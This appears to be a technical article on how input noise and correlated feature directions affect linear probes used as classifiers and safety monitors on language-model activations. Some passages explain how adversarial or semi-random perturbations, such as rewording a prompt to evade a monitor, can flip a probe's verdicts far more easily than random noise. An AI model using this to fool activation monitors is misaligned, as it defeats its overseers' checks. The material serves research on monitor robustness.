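# Robustness of linear probes to input noise when features are correlated

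## Linear probes, input noise and correlated features

A linear probe is a small classifier that predicts a property, such as whether a request is harmful, from the internal state of a neural network. A language model processes text in pieces called tokens, and at each layer it has a vector of d numbers for each token, called the activation, x. Typically, d is in the thousands. A probe multiplies each number by its own weight, adds the products to get a score, w·x, and classifies the activation as positive if the score passes a threshold. Here, "readout" means any weight vector w used to compute a score this way, and a probe is a readout with a threshold, fitted to labelled activations.

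The method goes back to *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), in which Alain and Bengio trained a separate linear classifier on each layer of several image-recognition networks. They compared these probes to thermometers and prevented them from influencing the network being measured. In ResNet-50, the probes' error fell almost steadily with depth, from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block, although nothing in training directly required the middle layers to be linearly readable.

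Fitting a probe means collecting activations with known labels and searching for the weights that minimise a loss. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which grows as the probe gives more probability to the wrong label. This loss is convex in the weights, so the search cannot get stuck in a worse local minimum. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) instead uses a hinge loss, which ignores examples already well on the right side of the boundary, and *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) builds its probe direction from only 16 pairs of prompts, each presenting the same task once as a test and once as real use.

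The threshold is a separate decision that depends on how serious each type of error is. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) chose their threshold on validation data by minimising a weighted error that counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack.

Researchers use probes to study what a model represents. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) injects one of nine sentences into a model's activations, uses a probe at a later layer to predict which one, and compares the probe's accuracy with the model's own accuracy on the same question. A probe's success shows that the information is linearly available, but not that the model uses it. Failure is only weak evidence that the information is absent, because above-chance accuracy is a lower bound on what is linearly available (*Open-Weight Masked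 Introspection*, 2026).

The other use is monitoring. Running a probe adds almost no computation, because the model computes the activations anyway. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Anthropic in which a linear probe screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a second stage that combines a probe with a separate language-model classifier. The system flagged 0.05% of production traffic. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), classifiers on activations run at every token that its most capable models generate in training and evaluations with tools, and they escalate possible problems to automated investigators that use more compute. OpenAI did not specify whether those classifiers are linear.

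### Features and noise in one activation

The analysis of noise needs a model of what an activation contains. The common one treats it as a sum:

x = Fa + η

Each column of the matrix F is a feature direction, the unit vector along which the activation moves when some property is present. The vector a holds the strengths of the k features for this input, and η is noise, meaning everything in x that the listed features leave out. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, state the noiseless version as the linear representation hypothesis, under which a layer's activations are approximately a weighted sum of feature directions. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, collect known exceptions, in which quantities vary along curves or concepts take up several dimensions.

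Applying a readout to this sum gives

w·x = a₁(w·f₁) + a₂(w·f₂) + … + w·η

To read feature 1 cleanly, w must have inner product 1 with f₁ and 0 with every other feature direction. Setting w = f₁ works only if f₁ is perpendicular to all the others; otherwise, w must point in a different direction. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the direction that represents a feature and the direction that reads it can be almost perpendicular, but not if both vectors must have length close to 1. A weight vector at a large angle to the feature must therefore be long, which magnifies η.

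### The long and short axes of a cloud

Suppose f₁ represents "this request is harmful" and f₂ represents "this request sounds harmful". The two are plausibly similar, so let their inner product be 0.9, which puts them 26° apart. If the two feature strengths vary independently across many prompts, each with variance 1, the activations form a long, thin cloud in the plane of f₁ and f₂. Its long axis runs along f₁ + f₂, where both features move the activations the same way, and its short axis runs along f₁ − f₂.

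Eigenvectors and eigenvalues make this picture exact. The activation covariance matrix Σ records how the coordinates of x vary together, and the variance of the activations along any unit vector u is uᵀΣu. An eigenvector of Σ is a vector v that Σ only scales, so Σv = λv. The eigenvectors lie along the axes of the cloud, and each eigenvalue λ is the variance along its axis. Here the eigenvalues are 1.9 and 0.1, so the standard deviation is 1.38 along the long axis and 0.32 along the short one. Activations with thousands of dimensions have thousands of axes, and the smallest eigenvalue, λ_min, is the variance along the axis where they vary least.

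If a request's harmfulness increases by 1 but it sounds no worse, the activation moves 0.97 along the long axis and 0.22 along the short one. If it sounds worse by 1 but is no more harmful, the activation moves 0.97 along the long axis and −0.22 along the short one. The movement along the long axis is the same in both cases, so the two features can be told apart only along the short axis, where the signal is 0.22. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 in every direction is small compared with 0.97, but about as large as 0.22.

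The readout in this plane that gives 1 for f₁ and 0 for f₂ has a weight of 0.51 on the long axis and 2.24 on the short axis. Its direction is 64° away from f₁.

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that probes for harmful requests flagged 29% to 42% of benign prompts that merely sound harmful, on a prompt set independent of the one used to fit the probes. Overlapping directions could cause these false positives, but so could a training set in which harmful requests nearly always sound harmful.

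### Three meanings of "correlated"

These two explanations are easy to confuse because people call both of them correlation, and noise adds another meaning of the word.

Feature directions can overlap. The Gram matrix G = FᵀF contains their inner products, with ones on the diagonal and the overlap of each pair off the diagonal. If all directions are perpendicular, G is diagonal and, as *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) notes, one can read each feature independently. G describes the model's geometry and does not depend on the dataset.

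Features can also occur together in the data. The covariance C of the feature strengths a measures this, and it depends on the dataset. For example, collecting harmful requests written in polite language changes C but not G.

The noise can be correlated across coordinates, and its covariance matrix Σ_η describes these correlations. Isotropic noise is uncorrelated across coordinates and has the same variance σ² in every direction, so Σ_η = σ²I.

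If the noise is uncorrelated with the feature strengths, all of these combine in the covariance of the activations:

Σ = FCFᵀ + Σ_η

For two features with overlap g, variance 1 and correlation c, the first term has eigenvalue (1 + g)(1 + c) along f₁ + f₂ and (1 − g)(1 − c) along f₁ − f₂. Increasing either g or c shrinks the second eigenvalue. The table lists these eigenvalues with the squared length of the shortest readout that isolates feature 1, which is 1/(1 − g²).

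| Case | g | c | Eigenvalue along f₁ + f₂ | Eigenvalue along f₁ − f₂ | Squared length of readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Similar directions | 0.9 | 0 | 1.9 | 0.1 | 5.3 |
| Features that occur together | 0 | 0.9 | 1.9 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Both | 0.9 | 0.9 | 3.61 | 0.01 | 5.3 |
| Similar directions, features that rarely coincide | 0.9 | −0.9 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 5.3 |

Similar directions and frequent co-occurrence produce identical eigenvalues but affect the probe differently. When only the directions overlap, every readout that isolates feature 1 is long and amplifies noise. When the features only occur together, w = f₁ isolates feature 1 with length 1, but it is hard to learn because the training data contain few examples of one feature without the other, and so little evidence of which feature the labels depend on. In the bottom row, the cloud is perfectly round,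 so the problem isn't visible in the shape of Σ, but the readout is still as long as when only the directions overlap.

Isotropic noise adds σ² to every eigenvalue of the covariance Σ, so none is below σ². It also adds variance in directions that no feature occupies. These directions can have the smallest eigenvalues, but they don't harm a readout that puts no weight on them.

Features that often occur together can also have overlapping directions. Prieto and colleagues trained small autoencoders, networks that compress an input and then reconstruct it, on records of which of 10,000 common words appear in a stretch of text, so they knew the features and their covariance. Words that tend to appear together received similar directions, because "December" can then help to reconstruct "Christmas". Clusters of related words stood out when the network had 200 hidden dimensions, faded at 800, and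 returned when training penalised large weights. This combination of overlap and co-occurrence is the "both" row of the table, which has the smallest eigenvalue. These are toy models, although researchers have reported similar clusters in language models. Shi and colleagues caution that the outcome depends on the training objective as well as on the correlations. For instance, features that rarely coincide can end up in nearly opposite directions, which produces the same tiny eigenvalue, but along f₁ + f₂.

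Real noise need not be isotropic. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, ran the same models on the same prompts with different batch sizes, the number of inputs processed at once. In a common 16-bit number format, changing the batch size changes the rounding, which moved activations by about 1% of their length. The rounding noise was strongest along roughly the same axes as the variation in the data, with a median rank correlation of 0.88. This noise should therefore affect a probe less than isotropic noise of the same total size if the probe reads along axes where the data vary little, but the rank correlation doesn't measure how much less.

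### Noise at use, noise in training, wrong labels

Rounding of this sort adds noise to the inputs when the probe is in use, after its weights have been fixed. The noise increases the variance of the score. From here on, "input noise" means noise of this kind.

Noise in the training inputs changes the probe's weights. Isotropic noise increases the variance along the directions in which the activations vary least and makes the signal there less reliable, so the fit puts less weight on those directions. The resulting probe separates similar features less sharply but is less sensitive to noise in later inputs. Deliberately adding noise during training uses this effect to make the probe more robust.

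Wrong training labels don't change the activations, but they fit the probe to the wrong target. They often arise from convenience. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* gives every token the label of the whole completion, so a harmless opening phrase is labelled harmful if the text turns harmful later. Cunningham and colleagues had the same problem with labels for whole exchanges. To address it, they averaged the probe's scores over a sliding window of tokens during training and weighted the loss towards the tokens that matter most. More precise activations would not have solved this problem, and cleaner labels do not reduce rounding errors when the probe is used.

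### Measuring a probe

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, 0.5 is chance, and anything below 0.5 means that positives tend to score below negatives. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), one probe direction reached 0.931 on one benchmark and fell below chance on another. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so it is convenient for comparing probes but does not fully describe a monitor.

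A monitor needs a threshold, usually one that keeps false alarms rare. The true-positive rate at a fixed false-positive rate measures performance at such a threshold. For example, if the threshold is set so that 1% of negative examples exceed it, the metric is the share of positive examples that exceed it.

Noise can affect the two measures very differently. For example, if the scores in each class are normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and the class means are 2 apart, AUROC is 0.92 and the true-positive rate at 1% false positives is 37%. If input noise raises the standard deviation to 1.5, AUROC falls to 0.83 and the true-positive rate at 1% false positives falls to 16%. The 16% figure assumes that the threshold has been reset to keep false positives at 1%. With the old threshold, the false-positive rate rises from 1% to 6%. AUROC doesn't reflect this increase because it doesn't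 depend on the choice of threshold.

Neither number measures how stable individual verdicts are. When Khatri compared pairs of runs on text the models were generating, up to 2.8% of the probes' verdicts changed between runs. AUROC changed by at most 0.05 points, because verdicts changed about equally often in each direction and mostly on examples close to the threshold.

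## Calculating how much noise reaches a probe's score

Whether noise changes a probe's classification depends on how much of it reaches the score and how far the score is from the threshold. The probe's weights and the covariance of the noise determine how much reaches the score.

### The variance of the score

If noise η moves an activation from x to x + η, the score moves from w·x to w·x + w·η. Suppose the noise has mean zero and is independent of x. The average score then stays the same, and the added term has variance

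Var(w·η) = E[(wᵀη)(ηᵀw)] = wᵀE[ηηᵀ]w = wᵀΣ_ηw

The weights are fixed, so they can be taken outside the average, and the result depends only on the covariance of the noise, not on the shape of its distribution. If the noise has a nonzero mean μ, every score also shifts by w·μ, and changing the threshold can cancel this shift.

For isotropic noise, Σ_η = σ²I, so the variance of w·η is σ²‖w‖², where ‖w‖ is the length of w. The score noise, meaning the standard deviation of w·η, is σ‖w‖.

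For other noise, it helps to use the eigenvectors uᵢ of Σ_η and their eigenvalues λᵢ:

wᵀΣ_ηw = λ₁(u₁·w)² + λ₂(u₂·w)² + … + λ_d(u_d·w)²

Each axis adds to the variance of the probe's score its noise variance times the square of the probe's weight on that axis. The readout that separated "is harmful" from "sounds harmful" had a weight of 0.51 on the long axis of the cloud and 2.24 on the short one. With isotropic noise of σ = 0.2, the noise in its score has a variance of 0.04 × (0.26 + 5.0) = 0.21 and a standard deviation of 0.46. The short axis contributes 95% of that variance. With more than two features, the smallest eigenvalue of the Gram matrix limits the length of such a readout's weight vector.

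Finding the noise variance in a probe's score, wᵀΣ_ηw, rarely requires estimating all of Σ_η, which has about 8.4 million distinct entries at d = 4,096. One can record activations for the same inputs with and without the disturbance, apply w to each difference, and take the variance of the results.

### Fixing the scale of the score

Multiplying the weights and the threshold by 10 doesn't change any of the probe's classifications, but it makes ‖w‖ and the score noise ten times as large. Robustness therefore can't be judged from ‖w‖ alone. For example, a stronger ridge penalty usually shortens w, but this doesn't make the probe more robust if the direction of w stays the same.

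The margin of an example is the distance between its score and the threshold t, |w·x − t|. Dividing the margin by ‖w‖ cancels the probe's scale and gives the Euclidean distance from the activation x to the decision boundary. This is because a perturbation r changes the score by at most ‖w‖‖r‖, and by exactly that much when r is parallel to w.

Noise sensitivity is the variance that input noise adds to a probe's score once a convention fixes the score's scale. To compare whole probes, one can rescale each so that its mean scores for the two classes are 1 apart. For example, suppose probe A has ‖w‖ = 2 and class means 1 apart, while probe B has ‖w‖ = 6 and class means 4 apart. Rescaling leaves A unchanged and divides B's weights by 4, which reduces ‖w‖ to 1.5. B is therefore less sensitive to isotropic noise than A, although its original weight vector was three times as long.

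Standardising the inputs can also make ‖w‖ misleading. Khatri, like many others, subtracted each coordinate's training mean and divided by its training standard deviation before fitting, so the fitted weights apply to the rescaled coordinates. Dividing each weight by its coordinate's standard deviation gives the weights for raw activations. For example, a fitted weight of 1 on a coordinate with a standard deviation of 0.1 becomes a weight of 10 on the raw activation.

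### The probability that a verdict flips

If the score noise is normally distributed with standard deviation s = √(wᵀΣ_ηw), an example with margin m changes verdict with probability

P(flip) = Φ(−m/s)

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Take ‖w‖ = 2, isotropic noise with σ = 0.5, and a margin of 1.5. The score noise is 0.5 × 2 = 1, so the margin is 1.5 standard deviations and the verdict flips in about 6.7% of cases. Multiplying the weights and threshold by 10 gives a margin of 15 and a score noise of 10, and so the same 6.7%.

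The probability falls quickly as the margin grows: it is 16% at one standard deviation, 2.3% at two and 0.13% at three.

The noise term w·η is often approximately normal because it is the sum of many small contributions. The approximation can fail if a few coordinates dominate the sum or if the noise has occasional large jumps. Cantelli's inequality bounds the flip probability for any mean-zero noise with the same variance: P(flip) ≤ s²/(s² + m²). In the example this bound is 31%, so the much lower figure of 6.7% depends largely on the assumption of normality.

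*On the Structure of Floating-Point Noise in Batch-Invariant GPU Matrix Multiplication* (2025) compares a normal model of rounding errors with the actual errors. The experiment multiplied random inputs by random matrices, one input at a time and in batches of 16, and checked whether the largest of 1,024 outputs changed. The model predicted a small but nonzero rate of changes, and none occurred in 10,000 trials. This is a weak test, since a true rate of up to about 0.03% could easily produce the same result.

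The flip rate over a whole dataset is the average of Φ(−m/s) over its examples. When the noise is small, only examples near the threshold contribute, and the average is approximately

flip rate ≈ 0.8 × s × (density of scores at the threshold)

The factor 0.8 is √(2/π), which comes from integrating Φ over margins on both sides of the threshold. For example, if two equally common classes have normally distributed scores, each with standard deviation 1, and their means are 2 apart, the density at a threshold midway between them is 0.24, so score noise of 0.01 flips about 0.2% of verdicts. Doubling the noise doubles the rate. The formula compares a noisy run with a noiseless one. If both runs have independent noise of the same size, the rate is √2 times as high. Real rates can be lower than in this example. Between Khatri's configurations, 0.076% of verdicts on prompts changed.

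### Random noise and the worst perturbation

Isotropic noise in d dimensions has a typical length of σ√d, because each coordinate contributes σ² to the squared length. But it typically moves the score by only σ‖w‖, because nearly all of its length is perpendicular to w. A perturbation of the same length pointing straight along w moves the score by σ√d‖w‖, which is √d times as much, or 64 times as much at d = 4,096.

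In the running example, with ‖w‖ = 2 and σ = 0.5, the noise has a typical length of 32 and shifts the score by about 1. A perturbation of that length in the worst direction shifts it by 64. With a margin of 1.5, random noise flips the classification one time in fifteen. An adversary who can choose the direction can flip it with a perturbation of length 0.75, about 2% of the typical length of the noise.

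*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) proves the √d factor for linear classifiers under uniformly distributed noise. In high dimensions, a linear classifier can therefore withstand random noise even when the two class means are close together. This means a probe that passes a random-noise test may still be easy to fool deliberately.

For normal noise with any covariance, Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, compared the size of noise needed to flip a verdict with probability ε with the distance to the boundary. They fixed the total variance of the noise at 1 and found that the ratio is, up to constants that depend on ε,

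‖w‖ / √(wᵀΣ_ηw)

With isotropic noise this is √d again. The flip formula above gives the missing constant exactly as 1/z, where z is the number of standard deviations that a normal variable exceeds with probability ε. For ε = 6.7%, z is 1.5 and the constant is 0.67, between their bounds of 0.43 and 1.35.

Franceschi and colleagues expect the ratio to be of order √d for typical weight vectors, because a randomly chosen w spreads its weight evenly over the axes of the noise. I would not rely on this for a probe fitted to correlated features, because such a probe puts large weights on a few axes. Its ratio can lie anywhere between 1/√λ_max and 1/√λ_min, where λ_max and λ_min are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of Σ_η.

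Many real disturbances fall between random and fully adversarial noise. For example, someone who rewords a prompt to evade a monitor has some control over the activation but cannot set all of its coordinates freely. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, 2016) studies this "semi-random" noise and derives bounds that move from the random case to the worst case as the dimension of the available subspace grows. A random subspace of dimension k contains about √(k/d) of the length of a linear probe's weight vector w, so the worst perturbation within it shifts the score by about √(k/d) times the unrestricted maximum. With d = 4,096, control over 41 random dimensions is enough for about a tenth of the worst-case shift. An attacker needs far fewer dimensions if they happen to align with w.

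### Bounds for perturbations of limited size

Sometimes one knows how large a perturbation can be but not its distribution. The largest possible shift then depends on how one measures size. If the p-norm of the perturbation, (|r₁|ᵖ + … + |r_d|ᵖ)^(1/p), is at most ε, then

|w·r| ≤ ε‖w‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1

This is Hölder's inequality, and ‖w‖_q is called the dual norm. Some allowed perturbation always attains the bound, so the bound cannot be tightened. If the margin exceeds ε‖w‖_q, no allowed perturbation can change the probe's classification.

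If the limit applies to the Euclidean length of r, then p = 2 and the dual norm is the Euclidean length of w. If each coordinate can change by at most ε, as with rounding to a fixed grid, then p = ∞ and the dual norm is the sum of the absolute weights. If the limit applies to the total absolute change across all coordinates, then p = 1 and the dual norm is the largest absolute weight.

The choice matters because weight vectors of equal length can have very different dual norms. If d = 4,096, ‖w‖ = 2 and the weight is spread evenly, each coordinate has an absolute weight of about 0.031, and the absolute weights add up to 128. If each coordinate can change by at most 0.01, the score can move by up to 1.28, so no combination of these errors can change a prediction with a margin of 1.5. If one coordinate has all the weight and ‖w‖ is still 2, the score can move by only 0.02.

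Rounding errors typically shift the score by much less than the bound, provided they are independent. Errors spread uniformly between −0.01 and 0.01 have a standard deviation of 0.0058, so the score noise has a standard deviation of 0.012 for either weight vector. For the evenly spread weights, the bound is about 110 times larger than that.

### Three shapes of noise

The same total amount of noise can affect a probe very differently depending on the direction of the noise. The table illustrates this with the two harmfulness features, whose activations have variances of 1.9 and 0.1 along the long and short axes. It compares the readout that isolates feature 1 with the readout w = f₁, which also picks up 0.9 of feature 2, under noise with a total variance of 0.08.

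| Shape of the noise | Score noise, isolating readout | Score noise, w = f₁ |
|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| All along the long axis | 0.15 | 0.28 |
| All along the short axis | 0.63 | 0.06 |
| Proportional to the activation covariance | 0.20 | 0.27 |

Isotropic noise here adds a variance of 0.04 along each axis, which is 2% of the variance along the long axis but 40% along the short one. The isolating readout depends on the short axis, so the noise degrades it more than it degrades w = f₁.

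**Noise along a single direction** u, with variance τ², adds τ²(w·u)² to the variance of the score. A probe perpendicular to u is unaffected, however large its weights are. For example, noise along f₂ has no effect on the isolating readout, which was built to give f₂ a score of 0. A probe with small weights can still do badly if it points along u. If the direction of a disturbance is known in advance, it may be worth making w perpendicular to it, although this also discards any signal along u.

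**Noise proportional to the activation covariance** has Σ_η = ρΣ for some constant ρ. The score noise then has variance

wᵀ(ρΣ)w = ρ × wᵀΣw

and wᵀΣw is the variance of the score itself. The noise is therefore the same fraction ρ of the score's variance for every w. In the table ρ is 0.04: the isolating readout has a score variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.04, while w = f₁ has 1.81 and 0.072. Small eigenvalues do no special harm, because the noise along a short axis is as small, relative to the data, as it is along any other. Large weights on that axis amplify both equally.

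This noise doesn't change which of two probes separates the classes better, either. For two equally common classes with a shared within-class covariance, the separation d′ falls to

d′ / √(1 + ρ(1 + d′²/4))

The d′²/4 term appears because Σ includes variation between the class means as well as within each class. With ρ = 0.04, a separation of 2 falls to 1.92. The new separation depends on w only through the old separation and increases as the old separation increases, so the better of two probes before the noise is still better afterwards.

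The rounding noise that Khatri measured roughly follows the axes of the data, so it is probably closer to this shape than to isotropic noise. But even a small isotropic component can leave a probe vulnerable if the probe relies on low-variance axes. If independent isotropic noise of variance σ² is added to noise with covariance ρΣ, their variances add, and the isotropic part is larger along every axis where the activation variance is below σ²/ρ. With ρ = 0.04 and σ² = 0.004, this means every axis with a variance below 0.1.

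### Input noise in deep linear networks

The same formula applies to a network made of several linear layers. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) studied two-layer linear networks, whose output is W₂W₁x, after training had minimised the squared error. They proved that independent input noise of variance σ² adds σ²‖W₂W₁‖² to the expected squared error, where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of squared entries). Their version has a factor of ½ because they define the loss as half the squared error.

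The result follows from the variance formula because each row of W₂W₁ is a readout of the input. The noise in each output has variance σ² times the squared length of its row, and summing these variances gives σ²‖W₂W₁‖_F². With a single output, this is σ²‖w‖².

The noise term depends only on the product W₂W₁, so it barely constrains the hidden layer. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ changes the hidden activations but not the output or its sensitivity to input noise. Braun and colleagues used this freedom to find a network that solves its task perfectly even though its hidden activations, when plotted, form the outline of an elephant. A network's robustness to input noise is therefore poor evidence about how it represents its task.

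Unlike input noise, noise in the weights penalises large hidden activations and large output weights separately. Braun and colleagues proved that the networks most robust to weight noise all have the same pattern of similarities between hidden activations. Dominé, Anguita and colleagues (2024) reached a compatible result in *From Lazy to Rich* by varying the relative scale of the two layers at the start of training. The final sensitivity to input noise was the same for every relative scale, but when the input and output dimensions were equal, sensitivity to weight noise was lowest with balanced layers.

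The effect of noise on a hidden-layer probe depends on where the noise enters. Isotropic noise at the network's input reaches the hidden layer with covariance σ²W₁W₁ᵀ and adds σ²‖W₁ᵀw‖² to the variance of the probe's score. Isotropic noise that arises in the hidden layer itself adds σ²‖w‖². Halving W₁ and doubling w leaves every score and the effect of input noise unchanged, but quadruples the variance from hidden-layer noise. If the inputs are uncorrelated with variance 1, the hidden activations have covariance W₁W₁ᵀ, so the covariance of the input noise at the hidden layer is proportional to that of the activations. A large ‖w‖ then doesn't by itself make the probe more sensitive to input noise, although it still amplifies noise added later.

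Braun and colleagues also tested networks with a ReLU nonlinearity, which sets negative values to zero, on images of handwritten digits. They changed the weights of trained networks in four ways that didn't affect the outputs on the training images. Of these, only adding weights along input directions that the training images never occupy made the networks more sensitive to input noise. Probes have the same weakness. Weights along directions that the training activations never occupy don't affect any training score, so the training data can't determine them, but under isotropic noise they add σ² times their squared length to the variance of the score.

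## The minimum-norm readout and the smallest Gram eigenvalue

Isotropic noise adds σ²‖w‖² to the variance of a probe's score, so the shortest readout that gives the required scores is the least noisy. Its length depends on how similar the feature directions are.

### Deriving the shortest readout

Suppose the k feature directions f₁, …, f_k are linearly independent, so none of them is a weighted sum of the others. The designer of a readout chooses the score yⱼ that one unit of each feature should produce. The list of these scores, y, is the target. For example, y = (1, 0, …, 0) isolates feature 1, and y = (1, −1, 0, …, 0) compares feature 1 with feature 2. The readout must satisfy w·fⱼ = yⱼ for every j, or

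Fᵀw = y

This is k equations in d unknowns, so if k is less than d, infinitely many readouts satisfy it. To find the shortest, split w into a weighted sum of the feature directions and a remainder r perpendicular to all of them:

w = Fb + r, where Fᵀr = 0

Multiplying by Fᵀ removes r and leaves FᵀFb = y, or Gb = y. The Gram matrix G is invertible because bᵀGb = ‖Fb‖², which is positive for every nonzero b when the directions are independent. Hence b = G⁻¹y. The target fixes b completely but doesn't restrict r. Since Fb and r are perpendicular, ‖w‖² = ‖Fb‖² + ‖r‖², and the shortest readout has r = 0:

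w = FG⁻¹y

Its squared length is

‖w‖² = yᵀG⁻¹(FᵀF)G⁻¹y = yᵀG⁻¹y

If the directions are linearly dependent, as they must be when features outnumber dimensions, G is singular and some targets have no readout that meets them.

The shortest readout is guaranteed to be the least noisy only under isotropic noise. With correlated noise, a nonzero r can cancel part of the noise that reaches the score through Fb. For any invertible noise covariance Σ_η, the least noisy readout is Σ_η⁻¹F(FᵀΣ_η⁻¹F)⁻¹y, which reduces to FG⁻¹y when Σ_η = σ²I.

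The same algebra helps diagnose a fitted probe w. The vector y = Fᵀw contains the probe's score for each listed feature, and ‖w‖² − yᵀG⁻¹y equals ‖r‖², where r is the part of w that doesn't affect those scores. For example, if ‖w‖² is 9 and yᵀG⁻¹y is 5.3, then r contributes 41% of the noise variance under isotropic noise. This part may still be useful if it detects a feature missing from the list.

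### The most expensive target

If the features are perpendicular, G is the identity matrix and ‖w‖² = ‖y‖². For a target of length 1, yᵀG⁻¹y is therefore the noise variance relative to the perpendicular case. Call this the cost of the target. In terms of the eigenvectors vᵢ of G and their eigenvalues λᵢ, the cost is

yᵀG⁻¹y = (v₁·y)²/λ₁ + … + (v_k·y)²/λ_k

The squares (vᵢ·y)² add up to 1, so the readout's squared norm is a weighted average of the 1/λᵢ. It is largest, at 1/λ_min(G), when y points along the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue.

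λ_min(G) is also the smallest value of ‖Fb‖² over all b of length 1. It is small when some combination of the feature directions nearly cancels. Changing the feature strengths in that combination hardly moves the activation, so only a readout with large weights can detect the change.

*Learning Fingerprints for Medical Time Series with Redundancy-Constrained Information Maximization* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) presents this result as Theorem 3.6. The paper's encoder compresses a heart, brain or movement recording into a small set of vectors (eight in the main experiments), and a training penalty pushes these vectors towards being perpendicular. In the theorem, the columns of F are one recording's vectors, scaled to length 1, rather than feature directions, but the algebra is identical.

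The theorem gives only a lower bound, σ²/λ_min(G), on the largest noise variance over unit-length targets, but the proof in the appendix establishes equality, since the eigenvector for λ_min is itself an allowed target. Li and colleagues also show that perpendicular vectors are the only optimum. The diagonal entries of G are all 1, so its eigenvalues average 1, and at least one must be below 1 unless G is the identity.

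Their experiments don't test the theorem. They measure classification on seven datasets, but they don't add noise to the vectors, fit the minimum-norm readout or report λ_min(G). The classifier also averages the vectors using weights that vary between recordings, so it doesn't apply one w with prescribed scores. The closest evidence is that adding the penalty to pre-training raised AUROC from 0.702 to 0.721 on a dataset of brain recordings and from 0.901 to 0.904 on one of heart recordings. These small gains could come from less sensitivity to noise, or from the vectors carrying more information because they overlap less.

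### Two directions with a cosine of 0.9

For "is harmful" and "sounds harmful", with an inner product of 0.9, G has eigenvalues 1.9 and 0.1. The cost then depends heavily on what the readout has to measure:

| What the readout measures | Target y | Shortest readout w | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the features | (0.71, 0.71) | 0.37f₁ + 0.37f₂ | 0.53 |
| Feature 1, ignoring feature 2 | (1, 0) | 5.26f₁ − 4.74f₂ | 5.26 |
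| Difference between the features | (0.71, −0.71) | 7.07f₁ − 7.07f₂ | 10 |

Reading the sum takes a readout with a smaller norm than it would with perpendicular features, because both features push the activation in similar directions. Reading the difference takes a squared norm of 1/0.1 = 10, the worst case. The target that isolates feature 1 is an equal mixture of the sum and the difference, so the squared norm of its readout is the average of theirs.

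Suppose a monitor runs two readouts, one to isolate each feature. Isotropic noise then gives the two scores a covariance of σ²G⁻¹, so each score has noise variance 5.26σ² and their noise has a correlation of −0.9. Adding the scores cancels most of this noise, but subtracting them amplifies it. If one score rises while the other falls, noise along the short axis is a likely cause, and the two changes aren't independent evidence.

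The same factor appears in *Quality of internal representation shapes learning performance in feedback neural networks* (2020), which studies networks that feed their output back into themselves. The paper derives the least-squares readout that outputs 1 for one activity pattern and 0 for another at angle θ to it. The readout's length is proportional to 1/√(1 − cos²θ). At a cosine of 0.9, this is 2.29, the square root of 5.26. The readout's length is also inversely proportional to the length of the first pattern, so a feature that moves the activation twice as far per unit needs weights half as long, which cuts the noise variance to a quarter.

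Overlaps this large occur in real language models. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.87 between the directions for two traits, "coordination" and "power". If this is their cosine, the noise variance is 4.1 times what it would be for orthogonal directions when isolating one trait, and 7.7 times when reading the difference. The paper is about steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations, and it doesn't measure noise. Its method includes a map from an activation to k coordinates, one per trait, in which moving along a trait's direction changes only that trait's coordinate. Each coordinate is the score of the minimum-norm readout that isolates the trait.

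Ogasawara and colleagues also describe an efficient way to compute the map. They find an orthonormal basis Q for the span of the trait directions, write the directions in that basis as V = QᵀF, and compute V⁻¹Qᵀx. Once they have the basis, they need to invert only a k × k matrix. Another of their methods adds d − k columns to F and inverts the resulting d × d matrix. The first k rows of the inverse also isolate the traits, but they are the shortest readouts only if the added columns are perpendicular to every trait direction.

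### Distance from the other features

With more than two features, the cost of isolating feature j is the j-th diagonal entry of G⁻¹, written (G⁻¹)ⱼⱼ. It has a simple geometric meaning. Split fⱼ into p, its projection onto the span of the other feature directions, and q, the part perpendicular to that span. The shortest readout that isolates feature j lies in the span of all the features and is perpendicular to every feature except j, so it must point along q. To give fⱼ a score of 1 it must be q/‖q‖², which has length 1/‖q‖. Therefore

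(G⁻¹)ⱼⱼ = 1/‖q‖²

and ‖q‖ is the distance from fⱼ to the span of the others. With two features at a cosine of 0.9, this distance is √0.19 = 0.44. Similarity to the other features matters only through this distance: a feature can overlap with many others and still be cheap to isolate if a good part of it lies outside their span.

Statisticians call this number the variance inflation factor. It is how many times larger the variance of an estimated regression coefficient becomes because its variable is correlated with the others. The usual formula is 1/(1 − Rⱼ²), where Rⱼ² is the share of variable j's variation that the other variables can predict.

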